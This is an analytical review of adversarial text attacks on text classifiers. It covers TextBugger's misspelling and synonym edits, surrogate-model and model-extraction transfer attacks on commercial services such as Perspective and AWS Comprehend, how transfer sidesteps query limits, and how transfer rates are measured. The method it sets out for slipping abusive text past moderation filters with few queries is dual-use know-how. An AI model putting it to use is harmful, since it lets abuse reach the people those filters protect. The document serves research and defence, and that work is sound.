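# How adversarial texts transfer between models and online services, and what that means for query limits

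## Adversarial text, surrogate models and query limits

An adversarial text is a passage changed so that a machine-learning model gives a wrong output for it, although a human reader still takes the same meaning from it. Researchers have mostly studied such texts with classifiers, programs that sort film reviews into positive and negative, for example, or comments into abusive and acceptable. Many companies keep classifiers on their own servers and sell access to them online. A customer sends a text, and the service returns a label and sometimes a confidence score. An attacker who wants a wrong label can try one edit after another on the service, or can test the edits on a separate model, because inputs that fool one model often fool others. Researchers call this transfer. It matters for query limits because a limit on calls to the service does not restrict attempts on a model the attacker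 runs.

Suppose a sentiment classifier correctly labels this invented review negative: "The songs are pleasant but the plot is dreary and I left early." If replacing "dreary" with "leaden" changes the classifier's output to positive, the edited review is an adversarial text, because no reader would think the reviewer liked the film. *TEXTBUGGER* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2018) defines this formally for a classifier F, an original text x with true label y, and an edited version x′. The edited version is adversarial if F(x′) ≠ y and S(x, x′) ≥ ε, where S measures similarity of meaning and ε is a minimum that the experimenter sets.

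The "same meaning" requirement depends entirely on S, a computed substitute for a human reader that can be badly wrong. Li and colleagues found that some word embeddings (lists of numbers that represent words) put "worst" and "better" close together, so a naive search for near-synonyms could turn a complaint into praise, and a classifier would then be right to change its label.

Images are easier to attack than text in that their pixel values can be changed by small amounts. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) describes the fast gradient sign method, which computes x′ = x + ε·sign(∇J). Here J is the loss, a measure of how wrong the model's output is. Its gradient ∇J gives the direction in which to change each pixel to make the output worse, and the method moves every pixel a small step ε that way. If pixel values run from 0 to 255, a shift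 of 2 yields a valid image that looks the same. Words can't be shifted by a small numerical amount in this way. The survey *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (Zhang, Sheng and colleagues, 2019) reports that gradient steps on encoded text produce invalid characters or word sequences.

Readers also notice edits such as an odd word, and a spelling checker may undo a misspelling before the text reaches the model. Deleting "not" reverses the meaning of a sentence, whereas changing one pixel in a picture of a cat doesn't turn it into a picture of another animal. So someone attacking a text model mostly works from a list of permissible edits, tries them on a model, and looks at the output.

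### Direct attacks and transfer attacks

The target is the model or service the attacker wants to fool. An attacker has white-box access if they hold the target's weights, and can therefore compute gradients, and black-box access if they see only its outputs. Customers of commercial services normally have only black-box access.

A direct attack on a black box queries the target itself. The attacker sends the original review and records the confidence score for "negative", then resends the review with each word deleted in turn to see how much the score changes. Starting with the word whose deletion changes the score most, the attacker tries several replacements for each word, keeps whichever lowers the score furthest, and stops once the label changes. With n words in the review, k candidate replacements per word and m words changed, this takes 1 + n + km calls. The thirteen-word review above,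 with five candidates and one changed word, takes 19 calls. A review of 150 words with ten of them changed takes 201. Li and colleagues reduce the number of calls by scoring whole sentences first, so that they can start with the sentences that most affect the classification. The procedure also relies on confidence scores, so a service that returns only a label gives the attacker much less information for ranking words.

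A transfer attack does all of this on a surrogate, a model that the attacker runs locally in place of the target. The 201 trials then take some computing time but no calls to the target. The attacker can also skip the deletions, since the surrogate's gradients rank the words directly. Only the finished text goes to the target. In the strict form, which Petrov and Hospedales (2019) call "one-shot" in *Measuring the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, the attacker gets no feedback from the target and so cannot adjust anything afterwards.

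The attacker may train the surrogate independently on similar data. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018), an overview of the field, says that the attacker then relies "somewhat on luck". Model extraction, which means training the surrogate on the target's own answers, requires queries to the target but makes success more likely, because the surrogate's decision boundary (the line at which the label changes) comes to resemble the target's. For attackers who cannot query the target at all, *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018) mentions attacking an ensemble of several surrogates at once. The same paper says that a direct attack is slow for each example but needs no preparation, so it may suit someone who wants only a few examples, while training a surrogate takes a large initial effort but makes each later example much quicker to produce.

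### Query limits

A query limit is any cap on calls to a service, and a provider can impose one in several ways. A rate limit caps calls per minute. A free quota caps the total number of calls a customer can make before paying. A price per call makes every trial cost money, though it sets no ceiling. Account rules let the provider suspend a customer whose traffic looks like an attack. Li and colleagues noted in 2018 that the text platforms restricted free use and that a practical attacker would have to consider the cost.

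These limits hinder a direct attack to very different degrees. The figures here apply invented terms of service to the 201-call review. At 60 calls a minute, the attack takes a little over three minutes, which won't deter someone planting one review, but a thousand such reviews would take more than two days. A free quota of 1,000 calls a month covers four reviews. At a dollar per thousand calls, each review costs about 20 cents. Suspension is probably the worst threat to the attacker, because 201 nearly identical texts from one account are conspicuous. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (Papernot, Jha and colleagues, 2016) made the general point early on that a large number of queries makes the attacker easy to detect.

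A transfer attack avoids most of this because it makes one call per text, and that call looks much like any other customer's. A rate limit or quota strict enough to block it would block every customer. The attacker pays the same price per call as an honest user and leaves no trail of near-duplicates for a detector to find. An attacker who extracts the surrogate still has to pay for the training calls, though only once. Not every text transfers, either. If a quarter of them do, the attacker sends four on average for each success. The effectiveness of a query limit against transfer therefore depends heavily on the transfer rate, and published transfer rates need careful reading.

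### What a transfer rate measures

Let A be the set of texts whose edited versions fooled the surrogate, and let t be the target model. The transfer rate is the share of those texts that also fool the target:

T = |{x in A : t(x′) ≠ y}| / |A|

In *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples Across Deep Neural Networks*, Gu, Jia and colleagues (2023) call the same ratio the fooling rate and describe it as the most popular metric in the field.

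Suppose that 100 edited reviews fooled a surrogate and that the target mislabels 30 of them. The transfer rate is 30%. Now send the target the 100 originals as well. It mislabels 18 of those, though nobody has touched them. That 18% is the clean error, the share of unmodified texts that the target already gets wrong. The full (invented) counts are these:

| | Edited version right | Edited version wrong |
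|---|---|---|
| Original right | 68 | 14 |
| Original wrong | 2 | 16 |

The edits turned 14 right labels wrong and, by accident, 2 wrong labels right. The obvious correction is to subtract the error on the originals from the error on the edited texts: 30 − 18 = 12 points. One could instead exclude the 18 reviews that the target got wrong from the start and report 14 out of 82, or 17%. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) did this in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, testing only images that all five of their models classified correctly, reasoning that transfer means little between models that cannot classify the original. In *Transferability in Machine Learning*, Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016) defined transfer as every input on which the target's own label changes, in either direction, which gives 16 here. However, the rates they report are plain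 misclassification, which would be 30 here. Readers who compare papers without checking definitions may therefore be comparing a 30 with a 12 that could have come from the same results.

Both corrections have problems. Discarding the texts that the target gets wrong leaves an easier set. Petrov and Hospedales went further and kept only images that all five of their classifiers got right with a confidence of at least 0.98. They wanted images far from the decision boundary so that random changes would not be counted as successful attacks, but this choice presumably understates transfer on ordinary inputs. Subtracting the target's error on the original texts from its error on the adversarial versions requires measuring both errors on the same set of texts. Reviews whose adversarial versions fooled the surrogate are likely to include many borderline cases, so the target's error on the originals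 may well exceed its published error on a whole test set.

Some work on text routinely reports the drop in accuracy that an attack causes. This is close to the with-minus-without difference, because it leaves out the errors the model already makes on unmodified text. *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification* (2020) tested attack phrases from an LSTM, an older kind of network for sequences, on a classifier built on BERT, a pre-trained language model. The classifier was right on 91% to 93% of unmodified reviews, and the phrases lowered its accuracy by 14% to 51%.

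The transfer rate T covers only the texts that fooled the surrogate, so it doesn't measure how many of the original texts get past the target. Suppose two attacks start from the same 1,000 reviews. A cautious attack changes one word per review and fools the surrogate 100 times; 60 of those texts fool the target, so T is 60%. A heavier attack fools the surrogate 800 times, and 320 of those texts fool the target, so T is 40%. Despite its lower transfer rate, the heavier attack gets 32% of the reviews past the target, compared with 6% for the cautious one. T is the right measure for an attacker trying to limit calls to the target, who never sends the texts that failed on the surrogate. A provider who wants to know what share of abusive messages could get through needs the share of all the original texts that fool the target. The two rates are close when the attack on the surrogate nearly always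 works, as in the digit experiments of Papernot and colleagues, who tuned their attacks until the source models misclassified almost everything.

Tuning that hard raises a different concern. Petrov and Hospedales point out that one attack may seem to transfer better than another only because it changes the input more. Almost any classifier will fail if an attack replaces enough words, whether or not the classifier has anything in common with the surrogate. Some targets are also so fragile that they fail on edits from any source.

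Yuan, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *On the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks against Neural Text Classifier*, account for a target model's own fragility by measuring a base transfer rate. They train the target model twice, with the same settings but different random initialisation, then attack one copy and test the texts on the other. In their worked example, model A has a base rate of 90% and model B one of 60%. Texts made on a third model, C, fool A 70% of the time and B 50% of the time, so C transfers better to A on the raw figures. But 70% is 20 points below A's base rate, while 50% is only 10 points below B's, so C is a better surrogate for B than for A once the targets' fragility is accounted for. Subtracting the transfer rate from the base rate should also cancel much of the clean error, because both rates include it.

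The subtraction can also make transfer look better than it is. If a robust target has a base rate of 20% and texts from C fool it 5% of the time, the gap is 15 points. That is smaller than A's 20, but it is three quarters of the base rate, compared with less than a quarter for A. When targets differ a lot in robustness, it is safer to look at both rates than at the gap alone.

### From images to text

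Christian Szegedy and colleagues first examined transfer in 2013. According to Liu and colleagues, Szegedy's group tested it on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, both between different networks trained on the same digits and between networks trained on separate subsets. A year later Goodfellow and colleagues called transfer the most intriguing fact about adversarial examples, and their one-step method made it possible to produce them with little computation.

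In February 2016, Papernot and colleagues used transfer to attack a network hosted by MetaMind, an online deep-learning service. They started with a small set of digit images, had the service label them, and trained a surrogate model on the labels. They then generated new images along the directions in which the surrogate's output varied most, and repeated the labeling and training. MetaMind's network misclassified 84.24% of the adversarial images they crafted using the surrogate.

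Query budgets were a concern from the start. Each round of this procedure doubles the training set, so an attacker who starts with 100 images has made 102,400 calls after ten rounds. Three months later, in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, Papernot and colleagues cut that to 3,600 by labelling only a random sample in the later rounds, because a real attacker may run into a quota or a watchful defender. Against a classifier on Amazon's platform, they needed only 800 calls to train their surrogate, a very simple model called logistic regression. Amazon's classifier then misclassified 96.19% of 10,000 altered digits, and a Google classifier misclassified 88.94%.

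The corrections above apply to the Amazon figure. The classifier was 92.17% accurate on the unaltered digits, so its clean error was 7.83% and the attack still raised the error rate by about 88 points. Fragility is harder to rule out as an explanation for that increase. The attack could shift every pixel by 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is a lot, and without a base rate nobody can tell how much of the increase comes from the similarity between the two models. They were considerably alike, since Amazon's service turned out to use logistic regression too. The team had trained the Amazon and Google models through its own accounts, so these were commercial platforms but not products that anyone relied on.

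Liu and colleagues skipped the extraction step, making no calls to the target service to build a surrogate. They altered photographs from ImageNet, a large image collection, using one network and tested them on four others. The networks had classified all the original photographs correctly, but misclassified between 61% and 95% of the altered ones. Images designed to produce a particular wrong label almost never transferred when crafted on a single surrogate, but did when crafted on an ensemble. The team's images also fooled Clarifai, a commercial image-recognition service, even though the team did not know its model, training data or list of labels.

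Zhang and colleagues credit Jia and Liang with the first adversarial examples for neural networks that process text, which they used to attack reading-comprehension models in 2017. Much of the early work on text assumed white-box access or needed manual intervention. In 2018, Li and colleagues reported that texts they had made against offline classifiers also fooled several commercial text platforms.

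## TextBugger: from offline classifiers to commercial text platforms

Li and colleagues presented the attack program TextBugger in February 2019 at NDSS, a computer-security conference. It has a gradient mode for white-box access and a query mode for black-box access. The team ran the query mode directly against fifteen commercial text services and ready-made models. They also ran the gradient mode against three small classifiers of their own and sent the resulting texts to ten of the fifteen. For those ten, readers can compare what an attacker achieves with unlimited queries and with only one.

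The texts came from three collections. IMDB holds 50,000 film reviews with an average length of 216 words. MR, taken from Rotten Tomatoes, holds 10,662 snippets of about 32 words each. For abusive language, the team used Wikipedia comments labelled by human raters for a Kaggle machine-learning competition. The team merged six kinds of abuse into one "toxic" class and kept 12,630 toxic comments and the same number of harmless ones. None was longer than 200 words, because some platforms don't accept longer texts.

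The three offline models were ordinary for their time: logistic regression, which adds up a weight for each feature of the text; a convolutional neural network (CNN), which detects patterns in short runs of neighbouring words; and an LSTM. On unmodified text, they correctly classified between 74% and 91% of reviews and between 88% and 94% of comments.

### How the attack edits a text

Against an offline model, TextBugger ranks the words by gradient and then works down the list much as a direct attack does, choosing one of five kinds of edit for each word. It can insert a space into a short word, delete an inner letter, swap two inner letters, replace a character with a lookalike or one from a neighbouring key, or replace the whole word with one similar in meaning.

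Four of the five are misspellings. They work because these classifiers use a fixed dictionary and treat every word outside it as the same "unknown" word. Misspelling "awful" in effect deletes it from the model's input, while a human reader can still read it easily.

The attack fails if the edited text's similarity in meaning to the original falls below a set minimum before the label changes. To measure similarity, Li and colleagues ran both versions through the Universal Sentence Encoder, which turns a sentence into a list of numbers, and took the cosine of the angle between the two lists. They required a cosine of at least 0.8, where 1 means that the lists point the same way. Le, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Perturbations in the Wild*, object that this kind of measure suits word replacements but not misspellings, because such encoders are usually trained on correct English. If they are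 right, the threshold guarantees little for the four of the five edits that misspell words.

A user study provides better evidence that the edits preserved meaning. Li and colleagues showed 500 unmodified and 500 adversarial texts to 297 workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks, and collected about three judgements on each. Every adversarial text in the sample had fooled the classifier it was made for. The workers gave 94.9% of them their original label, against 95.5% of the unmodified texts, so the edits had almost no effect on how people labelled the texts. Workers also marked anything that looked suspicious, and found 30.1% of the planted edits and 38.0% of the mistakes already in the texts.

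That shows whether readers could still tell praise from complaint, but not whether the texts looked like something a person would write. Le and colleagues checked this by searching for TextBugger's misspellings in real comments. For five common insults, about half of the variants (126 of 244) occurred on Reddit in comments by at least 50 people. For a list of over 3,000 offensive words, only 7% of the variants appeared in 34 million comments on news sites. Le and colleagues were promoting a rival attack built from misspellings that people really use, and their human raters preferred it by a wide margin on meaning and naturalness. Still, the counts suggest that the misspellings would give a moderator who reads the comments some evidence of tampering.

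### Direct attacks on the platforms

When it could query its target, TextBugger succeeded on 100% of the attacked IMDB reviews against both Amazon's AWS Comprehend and Microsoft's Azure Text Analytics, 97.1% against IBM Watson, and 70.1% against Google Cloud. Its lowest success rate across all ten sentiment targets was 65.7% on IMDB and 65.5% on MR. Against Amazon's service, it changed only 1.2% of the words, or two or three in an average review, and each success took under five seconds. DeepWordBug, an earlier attack that Li and colleagues ran for comparison, changed 10% of the words and succeeded 68.1% of the time against the same service.

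Toxicity detectors resisted the attacks better. Success rates ranged from 58.2% against fastText, an open text-classification library from Facebook, to 82.1% against ParallelDots, a commercial service. The rate against Perspective, the comment-scoring service from Google's Jigsaw unit, was 60.1%.

The most effective edit varied by platform. Inserted spaces were the most common edit in successful attacks on Azure and AWS, while lookalike characters were the most common in those on IBM Watson and fastText. An attacker who queries the platform directly learns which edits work on it, whereas one who crafts texts on a surrogate model gets the edits that work best on the surrogate. This probably explains some of the gap between the direct and transfer results.

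### Transfer rates and clean errors

For the transfer test, Li and colleagues made adversarial texts against each offline model and sent them to five targets per task. Some of the ten targets were not finished commercial products. Facebook had published the fastText model for reviews as a file, already trained on Amazon product reviews. For toxic comments, the team had to train both fastText and IBM's classifier itself, using 80% of the Kaggle comments. The offline models for toxic comments were trained on the same collection.

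Transfer rates ranged from 14.5% to 39.5% on reviews and from 23.1% to 54.3% on toxic comments. Li and colleagues called the transfer on reviews moderate and highlighted the highest rate for each type of text, 39.5% for Azure on reviews and 54.3% for ParallelDots on toxic comments, both with logistic regression as the surrogate. The table lists all 45 rates beside each target's clean error, which is 100% minus the accuracy the team measured on unmodified texts.

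| Texts | Target | Clean error | From logistic regression | From CNN | From LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | IBM Watson | 10.4% | 14.5% | 21.2% | 27.3% |
| IMDB | Azure | 10.4% | 24.8% | 31.4% | 26.7% |
| IMDB | Google Cloud | 14.7% | 15.1% | 20.4% | 27.4% |
| IMDB | fastText | 13.3% | 18.8% | 25.3% | 23.1% |
| IMDB | AWS | 24.7% | 19.0% | 20.0% | 25.1% |
| MR | IBM Watson | 16.0% | 22.4% | 25.3% | 21.9% |
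| MR | Azure | 32.5% | 39.5% | 28.2% | 17.7% |
| MR | Google Cloud | 23.3% | 31.3% | 21.0% | 22.5% |
| MR | fastText | 10.5% | 19.8% | 19.1% | 16.5% |
| MR | AWS | 26.1% | 29.8% | 20.5% | 18.7% |
| Kaggle | Perspective | 1.3% | 38.1% | 26.4% | 23.1% |
| Kaggle | IBM Classifier | 14.7% | 32.2% | 27.1% | 26.5% |
| Kaggle | fastText | 15.7% | 29.0% | 25.7% | 25.9% |
| Kaggle | Aylien | 25.5% | 49.7% | 52.6% | 31.4% |
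| Kaggle | ParallelDots | 27.6% | 54.3% | 50.8% | 28.1% |

Azure misclassified 32.5% of the MR snippets before any edits. If the 39.5% transfer rate includes those snippets, the edits may have added only about 7 points. The AWS results look like even weaker evidence of transfer, since the rates on IMDB (19.0% to 25.1%) are close to or below AWS's 24.7% error rate on unedited text.

This subtraction is fair only if Li and colleagues kept the texts that the target already got wrong, and they do not say whether they did. For attacks on their own models, they evidently removed such texts or did something similar. When they edited 10% of the words at random, they recorded a "success rate" of 2.1% against logistic regression on MR, although that model's clean error was 26.3%. A count of all wrong answers would hardly have been so low. They may have applied the same rule to the platforms, in which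 case the transfer rates contain no clean errors and all of the 39.5% is transfer.

Some of the figures do suggest that the team filtered out texts the platforms already misclassified. In eight of the thirty review results, the platform made fewer mistakes on adversarial texts than on ordinary ones. The oddest result is for Azure on MR with the LSTM as surrogate, where the error rate was 17.7% on adversarial snippets and 32.5% on ordinary ones. The LSTM was right on 80.1% of the snippets, and the attacked texts presumably came from those. If the team did not remove Azure's own mistakes, and the edits rarely turned a wrong answer into a right one, Azure's error rate on the original versions of the attacked snippets was at most about 17.7%. Azure would then have had to misjudge about 92% of the snippets that the LSTM got wrong to reach 32.5% overall, and two unrelated classifiers are unlikely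 to agree on their mistakes that closely.

Li and colleagues describe their successful attacks on reviews as making negative ones look positive. If they attacked only negative reviews, and if Azure's mistakes were mostly on positive ones, its clean error on the attacked texts could have been far below 32.5% even without a filter. The 39.5% could therefore mean anything from about 7 points of transfer to the full 39.5, and the published numbers don't narrow this range much. The same uncertainty applies to AWS and to Google on MR.

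Perspective misjudged only 1.3% of the unmodified comments, so the edits account for at least 36.8 of the 38.1 points from logistic regression and at least 21.8 of the 23.1 from the LSTM. ParallelDots has the highest raw rate, but it misjudged 27.6% of the unmodified texts, so only 26.7 points can be firmly attributed to the edits. The study's best evidence for transfer is therefore the Perspective result from logistic regression, not the figure that TextBugger highlights.

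Some figures also seem to have been copied carelessly. In the IMDB transfer results, the offline LSTM and IBM Watson have identical rates for texts made on logistic regression (14.5%) and for texts made on the CNN (21.2%). One match could be chance, but two in neighbouring columns look like a mistake. If so, the 14.5% at the bottom of the range may not be a platform's rate. The next lowest rate on reviews is 15.1%. The surrogates' own success rates on MR also differ between the direct-attack and transfer results, at 85.1% and 82.1% for the CNN and 80.2% and 88.2% for the LSTM. These problems don't affect the Perspective figures, but no argument should depend on differences of a few points between cells.

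### Did the attacker need a surrogate?

The large increase in errors shows that the edits worked on Perspective, but not that they worked because Perspective resembled the offline models. The toxicity results are open to a different doubt from the review results. Li and colleagues found that the words their program picked out in toxic comments were swear words, which anyone could have guessed. They also cite Hosseini and colleagues, who in 2017 sharply changed Perspective's scores by putting spaces or dots between letters, without using a surrogate. An attacker who misspelt every swear word by hand might have done as well as one who used logistic regression.

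TextBugger doesn't test how far the success rate on Perspective would fall below 38.1% if an attacker misspelled the obvious words without consulting any model. Its random edits can't substitute for this test, because the paper reports them only for the offline models, where they succeeded at most 2.7% of the time, and because they mostly change words that don't matter to any classifier.

On toxic comments, transfer rates among the three offline models averaged 28% (from 21.5% to 35.6%), and the three rates for transfer to Perspective averaged 29%. Perspective, a commercial system built elsewhere, was thus about as easy to fool as models that one team had trained on one collection. Rates for IBM's classifier and fastText, which were also trained on the Kaggle comments, were about the same or slightly lower. These comparisons are slight evidence that similarity between models is not the main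 reason attacks transfer. If it were, we would expect adversarial texts to transfer more often among the offline models than to Perspective.

One weakness of that comparison is that Perspective may well have trained on the same comments as the offline models. Jigsaw's name is on the Kaggle contest that supplied the comments, and Perspective's accuracy of 98.7% is far above that of any other model in the study. Shared training data would give Perspective more in common with the offline models than an outside service normally has. Nobody measured a base transfer rate for Perspective, and only Jigsaw could have. Shared fragility probably explains a good part of the transfer, but the study can't show how much.

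### The inference about call limits

Li and colleagues concluded from these transfer rates, in the paper and again on their conference slides, that "attackers can use transferability to attack online platforms even they have call limits". They did not test this by limiting their own queries, but the arithmetic for Perspective supports it.

An average Kaggle comment has 55 words, and the direct attack on Perspective changed about three of them. By the previous section's formula, with five candidate edits per word, that comes to 71 calls. Since 60.1% of the attacks succeeded, each success took roughly 118 calls, or more if failed attacks ran longer. With logistic regression as the surrogate, 38.1% of the finished texts evaded Perspective, at one call per text, or 2.6 calls per success. A tight quota would therefore have hindered the transfer attacker very little.

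The attacker can't choose which texts get through. This matters little to someone posting abuse in bulk, who can send everything and have 38% of it pass the filter. But someone who needs one particular comment to get through has a 38% chance with the first version, and could then try versions made on the CNN and the LSTM. Those would help less if all three versions tend to fool Perspective on the same comments, and Li and colleagues don't report whether they do.

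The conclusion is less certain for reviews. If the figures still include AWS's errors on unedited reviews, a negative film review that AWS misclassifies after editing may be one it would have misclassified anyway.

### Spelling correction and retraining

Li and colleagues tried two defences. In the first, they ran adversarial texts through a context-aware spelling checker from Microsoft before the target classified them. The attack's success rates on reviews, which had ranged from 65.5% to 100%, fell to between 20.8% and 38.2%. On toxic comments, the success rate fell most against IBM's classifier, from 61.8% to 14.8%. Against Perspective, it fell from 60.1% to 35.6%.

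The spelling checker was tested on texts from direct attacks, so the results may not hold for transferred ones. Both kinds consist largely of misspellings, and a checker would presumably repair many of them. But the attacker in these tests did not know about the checker. Li and colleagues point out that it corrected fewer than 10% of the whole-word replacements, so an attacker could use more of those. An attacker working on a surrogate model could also run a spelling checker locally and discard every text it repaired, without querying the platform. The paper does not report accuracy on ordinary texts after correction, which a provider would want to know before correcting its customers' texts.

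The second defence was adversarial training, which means adding adversarial texts with their correct labels to the training data. The team retrained each offline model with 2,000 of these texts added. The retrained models misclassified between 11.0% and 28.0% of the adversarial texts. Accuracy on ordinary texts rose or fell by a few points, and the largest loss was 4.1 points for the CNN on IMDB.

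As Li and colleagues describe the test, they ran existing adversarial texts through the retrained models rather than attacking those models afresh. This is in effect a transfer test, with the old model as surrogate and the new one as target, so it is more informative about transfer attacks than about direct ones. The defence did well on this test. The retrained LSTM misjudged 11.6% of the adversarial IMDB reviews, compared with 11.4% of clean ones. Logistic regression benefited less, misjudging 28.0% of the adversarial reviews and 16.5% of the clean ones.

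It is unclear how much the test texts overlapped with the training texts. For MR, Li and colleagues list all 10,662 snippets in the combined collection, so it is unclear what they held back for testing. They also acknowledge that the defender needs to know the attack and have enough examples of it, and attackers seldom share these.

### What became of the platforms

The companies told Li and colleagues that they would fix the problems in their next versions. Whether or not they did, several of the systems tested for the 2018 figures no longer exist, and others have changed but kept the same name.

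IBM withdrew Natural Language Classifier, the target in the toxicity tests, on 8 August 2022 and pointed customers to Watson Natural Language Understanding, the target in the review tests, which it still offered in August 2026. Google moved sentiment analysis to a model based on PaLM, one of its large language models, in version 2 of its Natural Language service, which became available as a preview in August 2023 according to Google Cloud's *Natural Language release notes*. Version 2 would therefore process a text that exploited the 2018 model with quite different software.

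Azure Text Analytics is now part of Azure Language, which Microsoft was still updating in June 2026. Microsoft's documentation for the Chinese edition of Azure lists 31 March 2029 as the retirement date for sentiment analysis. According to AWS's *Amazon Comprehend feature availability change*, Amazon closed three Comprehend features to new customers on 30 April 2026, but sentiment analysis is not one of them.

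The spelling checker has probably gone too. Microsoft's contextual checker was Bing Spell Check, which left Azure's AI services in October 2020 along with the other Bing search services, according to *Using the Bing Spell Check API*. Microsoft retired the public Bing Search APIs on 11 August 2025.

Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* sets 31 December 2026 as the last day of service for Perspective, the source of the strongest transfer result. The announcement cites lower demand for a standalone tool and offers customers no help with migration. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) treats the closure as a loss of measurement infrastructure, because researchers had come to rely on the service's scores.

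### Later tests

In 2022, Le and colleagues came closest to a retest when they ran TextBugger against BERT and RoBERTa. These pre-trained language models were newer than any in the original study, and the researchers had trained them further to detect toxic comments, hate speech and cyberbullying. They counted only texts that the model had classified correctly before the attack, so the model's ordinary mistakes do not inflate the success rates. TextBugger still succeeded on 76% to 94% of the texts against BERT and on 72% to 87% against RoBERTa, so pre-training had evidently not removed the weakness to misspellings.

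They also used BERT as a surrogate for attacks on Perspective, replacing TextBugger's edits with their own collection of human misspellings. The lowest precision they report for Perspective under these attacks is 12%. Precision is normally the share of flagged comments that are actually toxic, so this figure isn't comparable to the 38.1% from 2018. It still suggests that four years of updates had not made the service safe.

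In *Not-in-Perspective*, Alexiou and Mertoguno (2026) retested Perspective with a much simpler edit from 2017, adding "not" before an insult, and found that it still gave the negated sentences high toxicity scores. This is nearly the reverse of an adversarial text as defined here, because the edit changes the meaning but the score stays high. The test also involves no surrogate. They do describe one case of model extraction, in which Jain and colleagues trained a CNN on Perspective's scores and crafted adversarial texts against it.

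*Lost in Moderation* (2025) audits five commercial moderation services, including Perspective, Google's Natural Language service and Amazon Comprehend, and measures how often they wrongly flag or miss hate speech in ordinary use. Its results help estimate error rates on unaltered text, but it does not test transfer. None of these studies repeats the 2018 transfer tables on the current platforms. Anyone who wants to do so on Perspective has until the end of December and must work within their existing quota, because Jigsaw stopped considering requests for larger quotas in February.

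## Transfer among 63 text classifiers

The TextBugger tests left open how much of the transfer came from similarity between surrogate and target, because outsiders didn't know how the commercial targets worked. Yuan and colleagues avoided this problem in a study presented at the language-processing conference EMNLP in 2021 by building every target themselves. They trained 63 classifiers that differ in known ways, attacked each one, and tried the resulting texts on the others. The experiment can help identify which differences between two models make transfer fail. Its transfer rates don't estimate what an attacker would achieve against a commercial service, because the study didn't test any.

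### Models, texts and attacks

Sixty of the models cover every pairing of ten network designs with six kinds of input. Nine of the designs are one-, two- and four-layer versions of the CNN, the LSTM and the bidirectional LSTM (BiLSTM), which reads a text both forwards and backwards. The tenth is a six-layer CNN. Four kinds of input use whole words, with embeddings that start out random or come from a public collection (GloVe, word2vec or fastText). The fifth uses single characters. The sixth combines words and characters through ELMo, a pre-trained network that computes a word's embedding from its context. The last three models are BERT and its relatives RoBERTa and ALBERT, which split text into word pieces.

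The texts came from two datasets, MR (short film reviews) and AG News (news items on world affairs, sport, business, or science and technology). All the models for each dataset used the same training set.

Yuan and colleagues used two attacks, PWWS and a genetic algorithm (GA). PWWS is a greedy method that ranks words by their influence on the output and replaces them one after another. The GA keeps a population of edited texts and repeatedly combines and mutates the most successful. Both replace whole words with synonyms of the same part of speech from WordNet, a lexical database. Neither misspells words, so the results on tokenisation may not hold for TextBugger's edits. The original GA also used a language model to discard synonyms that didn't fit the context. Yuan and colleagues switched this check off because it would have removed about 65% of the candidates and made the two attacks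 hard to compare. Some of the GA's texts probably read worse as a result.

The researchers attacked 1,000 test texts on each source model, randomly chose 500 of the altered texts that fooled it, and tested these on the other models. With 63 models, this gives 3,906 ordered pairs of source and target models for each collection and attack.

### Which differences matter most

To rank the factors, the team compared models that differ in only one of them. For example, they tested a two-layer word-level LSTM with random embeddings on adversarial texts made using a two-layer word-level CNN with random embeddings, so only the architecture differed. They then compared each transfer rate with the target's base transfer rate. The table shows, for each factor, how many percentage points the transfer rate fell below the base rate on average when the surrogate and target differed in that factor.

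| Factor that differs | AG News, PWWS | AG News, GA | MR, PWWS | MR, GA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokenisation | 28.6 | 3.0 | 28.5 | 4.9 |
| Architecture | 19.7 | 1.8 | 14.5 | 2.1 |
| Embedding | 8.5 | 1.5 | 11.4 | 1.5 |
| Capacity (number of layers) | 6.6 | 1.3 | 4.5 | 1.1 |

With PWWS on AG News, an attacker who gets only the tokenisation wrong loses more than four times as many points as one who gets only the depth wrong.

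The order is the same with the GA, but it means much less because the gaps are so small. Embedding and capacity differ by 0.2 points on AG News, and the table has no margins of error. It also leaves out the base rates, which would matter a great deal to an attacker. Without them, a small gap could mean that the GA's texts fool almost any model, or that they seldom fool even a copy of the model they were made on.

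One example in the study suggests why tokenisation matters so much. The team replaced "Storage" in a headline about storage and servers with various synonyms and recorded how much each lowered the score of the correct label. In each of the twelve word-level models shown, "entrepot" and "storehouse" had the same effect to two decimal places. The likeliest reason is that neither word was in the models' dictionary, so both counted as "unknown", like TextBugger's misspellings. The two words had different effects on the character-level models, presumably because their letters differ. Using a rare synonym thus amounts to deleting the word for every word-level model, but this doesn't work against character-level models. This is only one headline, though, and "depot", a more common word, had a larger effect than either on most of the word-level models.

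The ranking also depends on how far the team varied each factor. Capacity comes last, but the grid only covers one to six layers. An attacker today might use a small local model against a service hundreds of times its size, and we can't infer from the ranking how much that difference would matter. The design also doesn't fully separate tokenisation from pre-training, since every model that combines words and characters also uses ELMo's pre-trained network. With the three BERT models, architecture, tokenisation and pre-training all change at once.

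### Is BERT a good surrogate?

The next table gives transfer rates by architecture for AG News under PWWS. Each cell is the average over all pairs of models of the two kinds. "BERT group" covers BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT.

| Texts made on | Target: LSTM | Target: BiLSTM | Target: CNN | Target: BERT group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 44.8% | 39.4% | 35.3% | 19.0% |
| BiLSTM | 38.7% | 42.0% | 33.7% | 18.3% |
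| CNN | 34.3% | 33.4% | 44.2% | 16.9% |
| BERT group | 35.7% | 34.6% | 34.8% | 39.6% |

Transfer between LSTM and BERT models isn't symmetric. Adversarial texts made against LSTMs fooled the BERT group 19.0% of the time, whereas those made against BERT models fooled the LSTMs 35.7% of the time. These rates may include texts that the models misclassified even before they were edited, so the edits themselves may have fooled the BERT group less often than 19.0% of the time. Yuan and colleagues suggest that BERT models are harder to fool because they spread their weight over more words of a text, so changing a few matters less.

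Their table hardly supports their further claim that texts made on BERT models transfer slightly worse than others. The BERT group is the second-best source from another architecture against LSTMs, BiLSTMs and CNNs. Against LSTMs, for example, it comes behind the BiLSTMs and ahead of the CNNs.

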